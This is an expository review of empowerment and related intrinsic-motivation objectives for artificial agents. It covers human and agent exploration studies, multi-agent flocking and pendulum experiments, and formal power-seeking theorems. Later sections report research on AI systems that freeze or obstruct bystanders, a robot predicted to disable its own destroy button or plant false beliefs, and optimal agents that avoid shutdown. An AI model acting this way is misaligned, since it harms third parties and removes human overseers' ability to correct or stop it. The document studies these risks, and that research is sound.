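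This reasoning extends to objectives calculated from sensor values. Suppose a box can set a sensor to any of 256 readings. An agent that cycles through them in order would get 8 bits of predictive information. An agent that can choose any reading would have 8 bits of empowerment after a single step, compared with 5.93 bits for five steps on an open grid. An agent that maximizes empowerment should therefore stay near the box if the sensor reading counts as the outcome, but the box adds no empowerment if the outcome is the agent's true position in the room.

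The agents in the grid and block worlds couldn't alter their own sensors, so those experiments don't test this forecast. But the ant that earned high scores by slightly changing its posture found a milder version of the same solution.

### People and agents in Crafter

*Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared people with artificial agents in the survival game Crafter. The agent in *Scaling Empowered Agents* played a faster version of the same game. The researchers let 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12 play for up to 20 minutes, without giving them a goal or showing them a score. On average, the children took more than 1,300 actions and the adults more than 2,700.

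The researchers also trained three kinds of agent for a million steps each, with 13 copies of each kind. APT agents earned rewards for visiting varied states, NovelD agents for reaching unfamiliar ones, and control agents for the game's achievements. A fourth kind acted at random, and none of the four maximised empowerment.

Lidayan and colleagues calculated three quantities from each player's record. They defined a state as the object in front of the player, the player's inventory and any improvement in health, food, water or energy, and they left out ordinary movement. Entropy measured how evenly the player's time was spread over different states. Information gain measured how often the player tried something new. A player's first use of an action in a given state added ln 2, or 0.69, to the total, the second added 0.41 and the tenth 0.10. The researchers then divided the total by the number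 of actions. Empowerment was the sum, over all states, of each state's one-step channel capacity, based on what the player had seen each action do there.

Adults made more progress than the agents with intrinsic rewards and scored higher than all the trained agents on entropy, information gain and empowerment. NovelD agents did about as well as the children, except that the children covered more of the map. Adults who reached more achievements also scored higher on all three quantities. Among children, overall achievement rose with entropy and empowerment but not with information gain. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that children may try many actions that have no effect, which count as new information but don't lead to achievements.

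The result for information gain is less certain than the other two because the study's 2025 preprint, *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, found no such link in adults either.

The researchers write that empowerment appeared to drive human performance, along with entropy and information gain, but the correlations are weak evidence that it did. A player who makes a pickaxe can mine stone, which leads to new inventories and new things to control, so entropy and total empowerment would rise with achievements whatever the player's motive. The preprint also reports that 77 per cent of the children and 54 per cent of the adults had played Minecraft, a similar game, so many probably knew that wood is useful for making tools.

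Some players may have set themselves goals. Ten of the children talked to themselves enough for the researchers to analyse what they said. Those who mentioned goals more often, such as needing meat, reached more achievements per episode, with a correlation of 0.8. Stating a goal may help, or children who were doing well may have had more goals to talk about.

In the preprint, entropy rose quickly and then levelled off for both people and agents, while empowerment kept rising steadily. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that entropy may be a better guide early in exploration and empowerment a better guide later, so a program might combine them.

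However, the formulas would produce roughly this pattern even if what the players wanted didn't change. Suppose a player has visited 10 states equally often, then 100, then 1,000, and has 1 bit of control in each. Entropy rises from 3.3 bits to 6.6 and then 10, because it grows with the logarithm of the number of states. Total empowerment rises from 10 bits to 100 and then 1,000, because the researchers add it up across states. Dividing the total by the number of states would show whether players were moving into situations that gave them more control.

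### What running the agents added

The broadest differences follow from the formulas. Someone who had never run a MOP agent could predict that it would keep moving and avoid death, and that raising β would draw it towards noise. When the researchers made pushes sometimes fail on one half of the cart's track, the MOP agent with β = 1 preferred that half most strongly at an intermediate failure rate. Uncertainty peaks at an intermediate rate because a push that always fails is as predictable as one that always works. Finding the exact rate the agent prefers most takes a calculation, because failed pushes also make the pole more likely to fall.

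It is harder to predict what kind of behaviour an objective will produce. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues put a simulated mouse in a grid with a cat that chased it, one food source, an obstacle and a home that the cat couldn't enter. The mouse that followed the maximum occupancy principle (MOP) often teased the cat, led it round the obstacle and then ate the unguarded food. It went clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often. A mouse that earned a point for each step it survived went clockwise in up to 90 per cent of its circuits, even though the researchers had made some of its actions random so that the two mice's lifespans matched.

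The even split between routes follows from the formula, which gives equally good routes equal probability. The formula alone doesn't show that the mouse will lure the cat away, because that depends on where the food, the obstacle and the cat are. But the grid was small enough to solve exactly, so the researchers could have calculated this behaviour before watching a mouse. They couldn't solve the problem exactly for a simulated four-legged robot, so they had to train it by trial and error. As the formula implies, the robot kept moving in varied ways and learned not to fall, but it became clear only after training that it would sometimes jump and spin.

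Even the broad forecast failed in Crafter, where APT agents were rewarded for entropy but ended up with lower entropy than the NovelD agents and the control agents, which were not. The APT agents may have learned poorly, but the choice of sensors may also explain the result. APT's reward measured variety in an abstract summary of everything the agent could see, whereas Lidayan and colleagues measured variety in the inventory, the object ahead and any improvement in the player's condition. An agent could therefore earn APT's reward by seeing many different landscapes without ever picking anything up.

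## Several agents in one world

The agents in the four rooms and in Crafter faced hunger, predators and scripted enemies, but none shared its world with a second agent that also had an intrinsic objective. When two such agents meet, each one's actions change what the other can reach. To predict either one, we need to know how strongly they affect each other and what each is programmed to assume the other will do.

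### Other agents as interference

*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, by Tristan Shah, Daniel Polani, Ilya Nemenman and Stas Tiomkin, calculates empowerment for such agents with a model from radio engineering. When several transmitters share a frequency, each receiver picks up its own transmitter's signal plus interference from the others. Here, an agent's actions are the signal, its own later state is the receiver, and the other agents' effects on that state are the interference.

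With one direction of influence and Gaussian noise, an agent's empowerment in bits is

E = ½ log₂(1 + S/(N + J)),

where S is the strength of the agent's effect on its own state, N is the noise in its sensor and J is the strength of the other agents' effect. If S is 3 and N is 1, an agent on its own has 1 bit. A neighbour with J = 2 reduces this to 0.5 bits. The neighbour doesn't have to oppose the agent to do this, because any action the agent can't foresee blurs the results of its own.

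Each agent has limited power to divide among the directions in which it can push, and the best division depends on how its neighbours divide theirs. The program therefore uses water-filling to find the best division for one agent at a time, holding the others' divisions fixed, and cycles through the agents until nothing changes. The result is a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could raise its own score by changing only its own division. The program then picks the action that most increases each agent's score at the next step, assuming that the others do nothing. The agents therefore don't bargain with or threaten one another, and any teamwork or conflict comes from the way their bodies are connected.

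### Two pendulums and a tendon

In the first experiment, an elastic tendon joins the tips of two pendulums, each with a motor at its hinge. Each agent senses only its own pendulum's angle, and the horizon is 1.3 seconds. Since a single empowered pendulum swings itself upright, a forecaster would expect both agents to swing toward the top. Whether they get there depends on the tendon, through which each can pull the other up or down.

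Shah and colleagues tried many combinations of torque limits and recorded which pendulums ended up within one radian (57 degrees) of vertical. When one agent was much stronger, it tended to reach the top and stay there while the tendon held the weaker one back. When the agents were similarly strong, both could balance at once. No agent with a torque limit below about 0.5 reached the top by its own efforts.

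Both agents had high empowerment when they balanced together, but generally less than a strong agent had beside a much weaker partner. This is probably because, under the interference formula, a partner with little torque adds little noise. The joint balancing is a weak kind of cooperation, since neither agent's objective favours it over having a much weaker partner. It happens because neither agent is strong enough to hold the other down.

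The strong agent's higher score doesn't establish dominance in the strict sense, because the researchers made its partner weak by setting the torque limits. A closer test would be to leave both limits unchanged, hold the weaker pendulum upright by some other means, and check whether the stronger one's empowerment falls.

The researchers then had the right-hand agent choose the actions that most raised the left-hand agent's empowerment, while the left-hand agent went on raising its own. The left pendulum now reached the top over a much wider range of torque limits, including some at which it couldn't have done so without help. Giving the helper more torque widened the range further. A strong agent could now lift a weak one using the same tendon that had earlier let it hold the weak one down, so predicting the outcome requires knowing whose empowerment each agent is raising as well as how the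 pendulums are connected.

### Two flocks

The second experiment used 125 agents and the Vicsek model, a standard physics model of flocking in which each agent moves at constant speed and turns towards the average heading of its neighbours. Shah and colleagues let each agent add its own turning force, chosen to increase the agent's control over its heading. Agents affected only those nearby, and their influence was about 700 times weaker at distances of 1.8 to 3.5 units than at distances below 1.8.

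With only the alignment rule, the whole flock soon headed the same way, and the agents' average empowerment fell steadily. When each agent raised its own empowerment, the average stayed much higher and the flock never settled into a single direction. Starting from random headings, the agents gathered into thin strands and then into a single band that wrapped around their world, whose opposite edges are joined. Within the band, two streams travelled in opposite directions. Neighbours probably headed the same way except where the streams met.

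The explanation may be partly the same as for the upright pendulum. In an aligned crowd, the neighbours' pull cancels any turn an agent makes, so the agent has little control over its heading. If it faces directly against the crowd, the pull to the left balances the pull to the right, and a small turn either way grows. A further run with 100 agents fits this account. One agent, the "leader", raised its own empowerment, and the other 99 raised the leader's. The 99 lined up with one another, and the leader travelled against them.

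Charlesworth and Turner (2019) found almost the opposite in an earlier study, *Intrinsically motivated collective motion*. They simulated discs that move to keep as many different views as possible within reach, a rule they call future state maximisation. Each disc has a ring of 40 light sensors. A sensor reads 1 if other discs block more than half of its 9-degree field of view and 0 otherwise. At each step, a disc can go straight at one of three speeds or turn 15 degrees to either side. It looks four moves ahead, assuming the others continue straight, counts the different views it could reach after each of its five options, and takes the option with the highest count. A path that would end in a collision adds no further views, although the discs can pass through each other.

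Groups of 50 discs travelled in a compact swarm. Their alignment, which would be 1 if they all moved in the same direction, was about 0.98, within 1 per cent of a typical value for flocks of starlings. Collisions were a hundred to a thousand times rarer than a control rate. The rule has no term for keeping together, lining up or avoiding collisions, except that a disc can't count views beyond a collision.

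A rule favouring variety produces such order because, as Charlesworth and Turner explain, it counts only the views a disc could have later, not how varied the swarm is now. Discs that stay close and move together can rearrange themselves in many ways over the next few steps. Alignment helps keep neighbours in view. Two neighbours that travel in opposite directions at the normal speed of 10 radii per step are about 40 radii apart after two steps. At that distance a lone disc covers only 2.9 degrees, too little to trigger a 9-degree sensor, so it adds nothing to the count.

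The sensors therefore account for much of the difference between the two flocks. A disc's views consist entirely of other discs, so it loses options when its neighbours leave. An agent whose sensor reports only its own heading gains nothing from having neighbours, and their pull towards alignment limits its control. Shah and colleagues also stress the choice of sensor when they compare the results. But Charlesworth and Turner's discs also differ in having no physical pull on one another and in moving on an endless plane. Giving the agents in the Vicsek flock a retina and changing nothing else would show the effect of the sensors more clearly.

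*The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2015) had argued that agents in roughly the same place face the same branching set of future options and should therefore tend to move in the same direction. This is right for the discs and probably holds within each stream of the Vicsek flock, but it doesn't predict that the flock would split into two streams heading opposite ways. The prediction also depends on the discs' starting arrangement. Charlesworth and Turner found that discs that began far apart or pointing in many directions usually broke up into smaller groups, because no disc could reach the ordered state within the four moves it looked ahead. As the horizon was shortened below four moves, discs left the swarm more often.

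The swarm's behaviour also depended on what the discs assumed about one another. In one variant, each disc expected the others to steer towards a certain level of alignment. The researchers ran the swarm, measured the resulting alignment and used it as the expected level in the next run. Repeating this led to the same self-consistent value whether the initial expectation was above or below it. However, the swarm fragmented if the discs expected an alignment of less than about 0.9. Agents with the same bodies, sensors and objective can therefore form one flock or several, depending on how aligned they expect each other to be.

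Grouping may not require any particular objective. In *Parallel development of social behavior in biological and artificial fish* (2024), artificial fish learned collective behaviour under all four intrinsic objectives tested, and by the study's measure this behaviour was at least as strong as that of adult real fish. An observer therefore can't infer which objective artificial agents follow from seeing them move in a group.

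### Robots that keep a person's options open

The helpful pendulum is a very simple case of an older idea, a robot that acts to keep a human's empowerment high. *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) presented this idea as an alternative to the rules in Isaac Asimov's science fiction. Asimov's robots must not harm people or let them come to harm, must obey orders that don't conflict with this, and must protect themselves unless doing so breaks either of the other rules. His stories are largely about loopholes in these rules, which also require a robot to understand words such as "harm" and "order".

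Salge and Polani proposed measurable counterparts for all three. The robot protects itself by maintaining its own empowerment, since a broken robot has none. It protects its human partner by maintaining the partner's empowerment, since injury and confinement both reduce what a person can do. In place of obedience, it preserves the influence of the partner's actions on its own. The robot doesn't need to understand human language or conventions, and the same definitions apply to robots with very different bodies. Quanta Magazine's *How to Build a Robot That Wants to Change the World* (2017) contrasts this bottom-up approach with attempts to write a complete set of ethics for machines.

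Salge and Polani tested the idea in simple scenarios meant as proofs of principle. A designer still has to decide how much each of the three kinds of empowerment counts, because they can conflict, as Asimov's laws can. A robot that enters a fire to free someone, for instance, risks its own empowerment. The proposal covers a robot and one human partner, which leaves open how the robot should treat everyone else.

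### When helping one person harms another

*When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) studies that problem in a set of small grid worlds called Disempower-Grid. Each world contains an assistant and two simulated people, a user whom the assistant serves and a bystander. Both people earn a reward for reaching a goal square, and in some worlds they must touch a key first. Both can stand on the goal square at once and neither's reward affects the other's, so they are not competing. But they can't walk through each other or move the boxes in their way.

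The researchers first trained the two simulated people alongside an assistant that acted at random. They then fixed the people's behaviour and trained the assistant to increase the user's empowerment. The assistant had no information about either person's goal. It estimated the user's empowerment by simulating random moves by the user from the current position and measuring how much those moves affected the result. The researchers also tried three simpler measures of the user's options: the number of places the user could reach, the entropy of the final positions and their variance.

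They used four kinds of world:

| What the assistant can do | What happened |
|---|---|
| Walk around, and push or pull boxes next to it | It freed the user and blocked the bystander's hallway with a box |
| Walk around, and only push boxes | It helped the user less but harmed the bystander about as much |
| Move any box without being present in the grid | It reduced the bystander's empowerment |
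| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for four steps | It learned to freeze the bystander, and did so more often as training went on |

In the example grid for each world, all four measures led the assistant to increase the user's empowerment and reduce the bystander's. In the first grid, the user would have been just as well off if the assistant had stepped aside and left the box alone. The assistant never pulled the box back because its objective gave it no reason to. The bystander's loss was a harmful side effect rather than dominance, since the user's gain didn't depend on it.

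The freezing looks more like dominance. A bystander who can't move is less likely to get in the user's way, so the user may have gained control because the bystander lost it. The user's empowerment rose as the assistant used the freeze more often, but the assistant was also learning to move boxes at the same time, which could account for part of the gain. Training an assistant in the same grid without the freeze action would show how much the freezing contributed.

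Yang and colleagues then made 110 versions of the first world by moving the keys and goals. In 106 of them, the user's empowerment rose over training while the bystander's fell. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, where it kept the assistant from pushing the box into the blocking position. The harm also persisted when the two people had different goals. The result therefore depends little on what the people want, but all 110 versions had the same walls, boxes and starting positions. The researchers designed that layout by hand, with the user trapped in a corner and a hallway one person wide, and they say this kind of harm requires a bottleneck. Someone who saw the floor plan could predict the harm fairly confidently, but the figure of 106 out of 110 does not measure how common it would be in a home or hospital.

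The obvious remedy is to have the assistant maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. The researchers expected this to solve only part of the problem, but it worked better than that. In about half of the 106 harmful versions, the bystander's empowerment now rose, and in the rest it didn't change significantly. The bystander also earned more reward than with the assistant that served only the user, but the user gained less empowerment and earned significantly less reward. In the original grid, both people were still better off than with an assistant that acted at random.

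Yang and colleagues also see a practical difficulty, because the assistant has to know what actions every bystander can take. That is easy in a grid with one bystander but much harder in a hospital corridor.

### Measuring the power of many people

Adding up everyone's empowerment also allows an assistant to sacrifice one person for another, provided that the second gains more bits than the first loses. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, proposed an objective that restricts such trades. They also replaced channel capacity with a measure of how well people can attain goals they might have. The robot doesn't try to learn anyone's actual goals. It considers a wide range of possible ones and estimates C, the probability that a person who pursued a given goal would attain it, with a discount for delay. In the version they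 recommend, the person's power in bits is

I = log₂ ΣC²,

where the sum runs over all the possible goals. Someone who can choose freely between two certain outcomes has 1 bit. Someone with four possible goals, each with a probability of one half, has log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits. Squaring C gives the robot a reason to make a few goals reliable before it makes many goals possible.

The robot then combines everyone's power into a single number, P = −log₂ Σ2⁻ᴵ, summing over people. The table compares P with a simple sum for two people.

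| Power of each person (bits) | Sum | P |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 6 | 2.00 |
| 1 and 5 | 6 | 0.91 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 0.00 |
| 0 and 10 | 10 | Just below 0 |

Taking away one person's last binary choice lowers P, however much the other person gains. A parameter sets the strength of this protection, and at its next whole value, no gain by three other people with one bit each could make up for the loss. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives the form of these equations from axioms, such as the requirement that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one should raise the total.

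The full objective also adds up power over future time, favours steady power over power that comes and goes, and penalises uncertainty in a plan. The robot usually takes high-scoring actions, but not always the highest-scoring one. Heitzig and Potham call this soft maximisation. They recommend it because the measure is bound to miss some aspects of power, and a robot that always pursued the highest score might damage them.

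Many of the forecasts follow from how the measure allows for human error. Suppose a robot can choose how many options to put on a menu. More options make more goals possible, but also make the person more likely to pick the wrong one. If β describes how reliably the person chooses, the person has the most power with about e^β − 1 options. For β = 3 this is 19 options, which give the person 2.4 bits of power, compared with 1.8 bits for five options and 1.5 for a hundred. A robot that maximised channel capacity would offer as many options as it could. Even with 19 options, though, the person would pick the intended one only about 53 per cent of the time.

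The robot should also check orders before carrying them out. If a person makes a mistake one time in ten and slightly prefers quick results, asking for confirmation once raises their chance of getting the intended result, discounted for delay, from 0.89 to 0.96. Asking a second time lowers it a little because the person may also make a mistake when confirming. The robot should make binding promises about how it will respond to commands, since people can plan better when they know what it will do.

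Other forecasts are more troubling. Heitzig and Potham analysed a robot with a pause button and a destroy button, either of which it can disable. They predict that it will usually leave the pause button working, unless it expects people to press the button too often or its help is very valuable to them. Although the robot's objective doesn't include its own power, they predict that under most settings it will disable the destroy button, because its destruction would permanently deprive people of its help.

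Heitzig and Potham also suggest, without a formal analysis, that the robot might gain more power than the people it serves. If it does research and shares the results, some may be useful only to the robot because nobody else can understand them. It might also give people false beliefs about each other if accurate beliefs would lead to a worse outcome for them. Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether these effects are undesirable, since the robot would cause them only when doing so raises the measured power of people as a whole. But that defence depends on the measure and on the robot's model of the world. They warn that a robot could acquire a convenient but inaccurate model, and they call for independent attempts to find faults in the whole approach.

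The one simulation in the 2025 paper is encouraging but very small. A locked door blocks a simulated person from their goal, and they can't open it. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without knowing where the person wanted to go. With only one person, the experiment couldn't test the part of the objective that protects one person from another's gain. Disempower-Grid would be a natural place to test that part.

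### Is empowering people nearly enough?

*Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (Cannell, 2022) makes the boldest case for this approach. It starts from instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same intermediate ones. Whatever people want in the distant future, more knowledge, wealth, health and time will probably help them get it. Cannell concludes that a safe AI doesn't need a detailed model of human values and "simply needs to empower us."

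Cannell argues that a highly capable AI will need a model of the world that includes itself and other agents, and a way to estimate how much power each will have. A selfish AI would then differ from an altruistic one in whose future the program feeds into the estimate. If so, most technical objections to building an AI that empowers people apply equally to an AI that empowers itself. He thinks this might make safety easier than many people expect.

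He also accepts that both kinds of AI would begin by gaining knowledge and resources, so nobody could easily tell them apart by what they did or said. He suggests testing them in isolated simulations, where their behaviour might diverge sooner, and inspecting their internal workings.

As early evidence, Cannell cites an experiment by Tim Franzmeyer and colleagues in which an assistant acted to increase the number of places another agent could reach. It opened a door for the other agent and, if it looked far enough ahead, moved out of the way so that the agent could reach a reward at the end of a tunnel. With a shorter horizon, it stood in the tunnel entrance, because the tunnel offered the other agent few options in the near future. This preserved the agent's short-term options but kept it from reaching the reward.

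Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raised the same worry about people in a comment on Cannell's post. He argued that an AI that maximises our empowerment would want us to accumulate resources but not spend them. Buying a house or having a child uses up options, and most people want options so that they can eventually use some of them. The AI would also have a reason to make us want to accumulate without spending. Byrnes compared an AI that spends Monday gathering resources to give to someone on Tuesday with one that spends Monday brainwashing the person into being hungrier for power. Both leave the person with more power from Tuesday onwards, and he couldn't see how the formula would score the first higher.

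Cannell expected the values that differ most from empowerment to be the most likely to fade as humanity changes. Byrnes thought those values decide whether the future is worth having. He also doubted that an AI would learn a precise enough concept of empowerment. He had no idea, for instance, how someone would spend a trillion dollars to empower a pet turtle as much as possible. Even with a precise concept, he said, nobody had specified a training signal that would reliably make an AI care about empowerment. A person distressed by someone else's helplessness, for example, may help, but may also look away or stop caring about that person.

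Cannell replied that an AI more capable than people could create wealth for them directly, which would be more effective than brainwashing them into creating it. He agreed that a long-term view favours saving over spending, and proposed using learned human values for the short term and empowerment for the long term. He later suggested that the AI could maximise people's empowerment at a fixed date and be indifferent to what they did with it afterwards. Byrnes accepted that an AI with that stable goal would have no reason to stop people spending their empowerment after that date.

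The fixed date answers the objection about spending better than the argument about wealth does. But the AI would still have a reason to change people's desires before that date if different desires would make them more powerful by then. Learned human values might prevent this, but relying on them brings back much of the problem that empowerment was supposed to avoid. Cannell's argument also largely overlooks the risk to people who aren't part of the target. He allows the target to be one person or all of humanity, but Disempower-Grid shows that an assistant can empower its target in ways that harm someone else.

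### When dominance pays

The interference formula gives the amount an agent would gain by suppressing another. With S = 3 and N = 1, an agent on its own has 1 bit of empowerment. A weak neighbour with J = 0.5 reduces this to 0.79 bits, so the agent would gain 0.21 bits if the neighbour stopped moving. A strong neighbour with J = 2 reduces it to 0.5 bits, so the agent would gain 0.5 bits. If nothing connects the two, J is zero and the agent has nothing to gain. The incentive to suppress is therefore largest against a strong, closely coupled neighbour, but the pendulums show that a weak neighbour is the easiest for a strong agent to hold down.

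An agent may also benefit more from an active neighbour than from a still one. A weak pendulum can reach states with a partner's lift that it could never reach alone, and Charlesworth and Turner's discs lose most of their views if the others leave. Either agent would lose empowerment by driving its neighbour away. In the Vicsek flock, influence fades so quickly with distance that an agent could gain only by suppressing its nearest neighbours.

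Changing whose empowerment counts can reverse an agent's behaviour or shift its effects onto someone else. The helper pendulum lifts the partner it might otherwise have held down, and the assistant with the freeze action immobilises a bystander for the user's benefit. None of these studies gave a self-interested agent an action that only disables its neighbour, such as a brake on the other pendulum's hinge. The formula predicts that a pendulum strong enough to reach the top alone would use the brake, and that one that needs its neighbour to lift it would not.

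## Formal arguments about power-seeking

Many AI safety researchers expect capable agents to seek power whatever their goals are, for example by gathering resources and keeping their options open. This expectation rests on instrumental convergence, which is also the starting point of Cannell's case for empowering people. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves part of this idea for agents that maximise reward. An agent that maximises empowerment differs from these agents because something close to power is its goal, rather than a means to one. A homeokinetic robot also differs, since it has no goal that power could serve.

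### Power as average reward

Turner and colleagues work with a Markov decision process, a world with finitely many states in which the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. A reward function gives each state a number. An optimal policy collects the most reward in total, with later rewards discounted by γ. Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They therefore take many reward functions, work out how much an optimal agent could collect under each, and average the results:

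POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

V*(s, γ) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state s, and E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for starting in s, because the agent can't change it. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step, which keeps the result finite when γ is close to 1.

Suppose an agent comes to a fork. The left path leads to one final state, and the right path leads to a junction where the agent can choose any of three others. Once it reaches a final state, it stays there forever. Each final state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, and the agent cares only about its long-run average reward. All four final states are equally likely to be the best, and three of them are on the right, so the right path is better for three quarters of reward functions.

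If the rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the best of n rewards has an expected value of n/(n + 1). The agent can expect a reward of 3/4 if it goes right and 1/2 if it goes left. These values are also the POWER of the junction and the left-hand state, respectively. The one-step empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, at the junction and 0 bits at the left-hand state. In this example, going right leads to more power by both measures.

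### What the theorem proves

The theorem doesn't require random rewards. Suppose the four final states carry rewards of 10, 4, 2 and 1 in some order. In 18 of the 24 possible orders, the 10 is on the right. More generally, any order that favours the left path can be turned into one that favours the right by swapping the left-hand reward with that of one fixed state on the right. Different left-favouring orders always produce different right-favouring ones, so left-favouring orders can never be a majority.

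In the paper, "most reward functions" means most of the ways of shuffling the same rewards among the states. In general, the paper guarantees only that the path with more options is better at least as often as it is worse, which is weaker than 18 out of 24. Turner (2022) later proved in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that the share of shufflings favoring that path grows as more power is at stake.

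The swapping argument works at any discount rate, but only under strict conditions. The possible futures on one side must include a relabelled copy of all those on the other, and the agent must have no other route to the states on either side. Turner and colleagues accept that few environments meet these conditions. A second version covers more environments but applies only to agents that maximise their long-run average reward. It compares the states where an agent can settle and the cycles it can repeat forever, regardless of how the agent reaches them.

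The second version leads to the best-known conclusion, that optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown. Shutdown is a state the agent cannot leave, so it is only one place to settle, and most reward functions will favour one of the others. In Pac-Man, the game ends when a ghost catches the player, while a living player can still reach thousands of other places to settle. Staying alive is therefore optimal for most reward functions, even though few of them resemble the game's own score.

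These results mainly concern choices that an agent can't undo. If an agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ, or 0.01 when γ is 0.99. Empowerment behaved similarly in the closed room, where an agent that looked 20 steps ahead had no reason to leave the corner.

A clear difference in POWER doesn't always predict what an optimal agent will do. Suppose a north road leads to an inn, where the agent can stay for good or carry on to a crossroads. A north-east road leads straight to the crossroads, from which the agent can reach a farm or a mill and settle there. With γ close to 1 and uniform rewards, the inn has a POWER of 3/4, because the agent can still settle in any of the three places, and the crossroads has a POWER of only 2/3. But the inn is the best of the three places for only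 a third of reward functions. For the other two thirds, stopping at the inn wastes a step, so the agent should take the north-east road. Turner and colleagues prove this with a counterexample that has the same figures.

### One objective among many

The theorem compares a reward function with its shuffled versions, whereas an intrinsic objective is a single function that a designer has written down. Suppose the agent at the fork can also wait at the junction, which raises the junction's empowerment to 2 bits, and let each state's reward be its empowerment. The junction then has a reward of 2 and the four final states have 0. Shuffling can put the 2 in any of these five states. Four of the placements favour going right, but the fifth puts the 2 in the dead end on the left, and an agent with that reward would go left and stay there. That shuffled function is no longer empowerment, so counting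 such functions does not help predict what an agent with the original function will do.

Some intrinsic objectives also don't fit the model. The theorem requires a reward for each state and a policy that maximises that reward over the future. TiPI depends on the controller as well as the robot's situation, and the rule that follows its gradient doesn't maximise it even for one neuron. Homeokinesis changes the controller in response to the latest error without comparing possible futures, and DEP has no objective.

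Turner extended the results beyond optimal policies to a wide range of procedures that someone can redirect towards different outcomes by changing a parameter, including many methods of training an agent on a reward. A designer can change a homeokinetic robot's learning rate or sensors, but the robot has no setting that assigns values to outcomes. It is unclear what redirecting such a robot would involve, and until that is settled, the extended theorem can't be used to predict its behaviour.

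Looking at each objective directly is more informative. Empowerment favours keeping options open by definition. At the fork, a greedy empowerment-maximiser always goes right, whereas a reward-maximiser does so for three quarters of reward functions. The reward-maximiser then enters the best final state and gives up the other two, while the empowerment-maximiser waits at the junction if it can, because each final state has zero empowerment.

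Predictive information counts variety in actual sensor readings, so options the agent doesn't use add nothing to it. The table compares scores for an agent whose sensor measures its location.

| Situation | Predictive information (bits) | One-step empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting at the junction | 0 | 2 |
| Riding a conveyor belt past four places in turn, with no way off | 2 | 0 |
| Standing in a dead end | 0 | 0 |

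An agent that planned ahead to maximise predictive information would leave the junction for the conveyor belt and lose all influence over where it went. In other situations, the two objectives favour the same action. A wheeled robot jammed against a wall has constant sensor readings and few places to go, so moving away raises both scores. Maximising predictive information therefore favours having options only where having and using them makes the sensor stream richer.

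The same is true of homeokinesis, except that the robot responds to what it is touching now. If a wall or a pit gives its joints a varied but predictable response, nothing in the rule favours leaving. Similarly, nothing in the TiPI rule made the rolling robot avoid the edge of its table, and people had to keep it from falling off.

### Where empowerment and POWER disagree

Turner and colleagues argue that empowerment sometimes misjudges how much control an agent has, partly because it depends on a horizon that the designer has to choose. Suppose an agent must alternate between a hall and one of two side rooms. Starting from the hall, it can be in either room after an odd number of steps, so it has 1 bit of empowerment, but after an even number it is always back in the hall and has none. Its empowerment therefore keeps alternating between 1 and 0 bits as the horizon grows, whereas POWER converges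 as γ approaches 1.

Another problem is that ordinary empowerment counts only where the agent ends up. For example, one restaurant might always serve soup with cake and fish with fruit, while another lets diners combine the dishes freely. Both offer two main courses and two desserts, so empowerment is 1 bit whether it is measured at the main course or at dessert. But the second restaurant gives diners more control over the whole meal. If a diner's liking for each dish is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the best available meal has an expected total liking of 1.23 at the first restaurant and 1.33 at the second.

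Turner and colleagues acknowledge that counting whole sequences of states, instead of final states, could fix this. The first restaurant would then have 1 bit and the second 2. They still prefer POWER for reward-maximising agents because it comes from the quantity those agents maximise. But the equal scores of 1 bit correctly predict that an agent with ordinary empowerment as its objective would be indifferent between the two restaurants, even though one gives it more control.

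POWER is defined for an optimal agent, so it also counts outcomes that a real agent may be unable to find. For example, it implies that each of us has the power to win the lottery, because some sequence of choices would lead us to buy the winning ticket. Turner and colleagues suggest averaging over the policies that an agent knows. In their example, three of five final states are easy to find, and each of the other two requires one exact action out of an astronomically large number. With uniform rewards, the agent's power is 1/2 while it acts at random, 3/4 once it has learned to reach the three easy states, and 5/6 if it can reach all five. Empowerment needs the same correction, because channel capacity is also calculated as if the agent could find every action that matters.

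### Influence that serves no goal

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect empowerment to the ability to attain goals by way of a third quantity, goal revelation. This is the number of bits that an observer learns about a person's goal by watching what happens. Their theorem puts the quantities in order:

floor from attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ information from actions ≤ empowerment.

Heitzig and Potham's measure of how reliably a person could attain each of many goals gives a lower bound on that person's empowerment. If the person usually attains their goal, an observer can infer the goal from the outcome. The goal can affect the outcome only through the person's actions, so the outcome can't carry more information about the goal than those actions contribute. Empowerment is the most information that any way of acting could contribute. The proof treats the whole course of events as the outcome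 and lets the person react along the way. It assumes that the goals are equally likely and that no course of events satisfies two of them.

If a person can reliably attain any one of four goals, they have at least 2 bits of empowerment, because an observer learns 2 bits from seeing which goal they attain. But high empowerment doesn't guarantee that a person can attain their goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues consider a robot that can either unlock a board of seven switches or let a person pursue four goals, but not both. The person has three steps. With the board, they have eight distinguishable moves at each step, which gives 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits. With the goals, they can attain one of four at any of the three steps, or none at all, which gives 13 possible courses and log₂ 13 ≈ 3.70 bits. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would therefore unlock the switches and leave all four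 goals out of reach.

Revealing what a person wants doesn't guarantee that they get it, either. In a simple example, a person chooses between two buttons, each of which produces its labelled result nine times in ten and otherwise does nothing. An observer learns 0.9 bits about which result the person wanted. Swapping the wires doesn't change how much the observer learns, but the person never gets the intended result.

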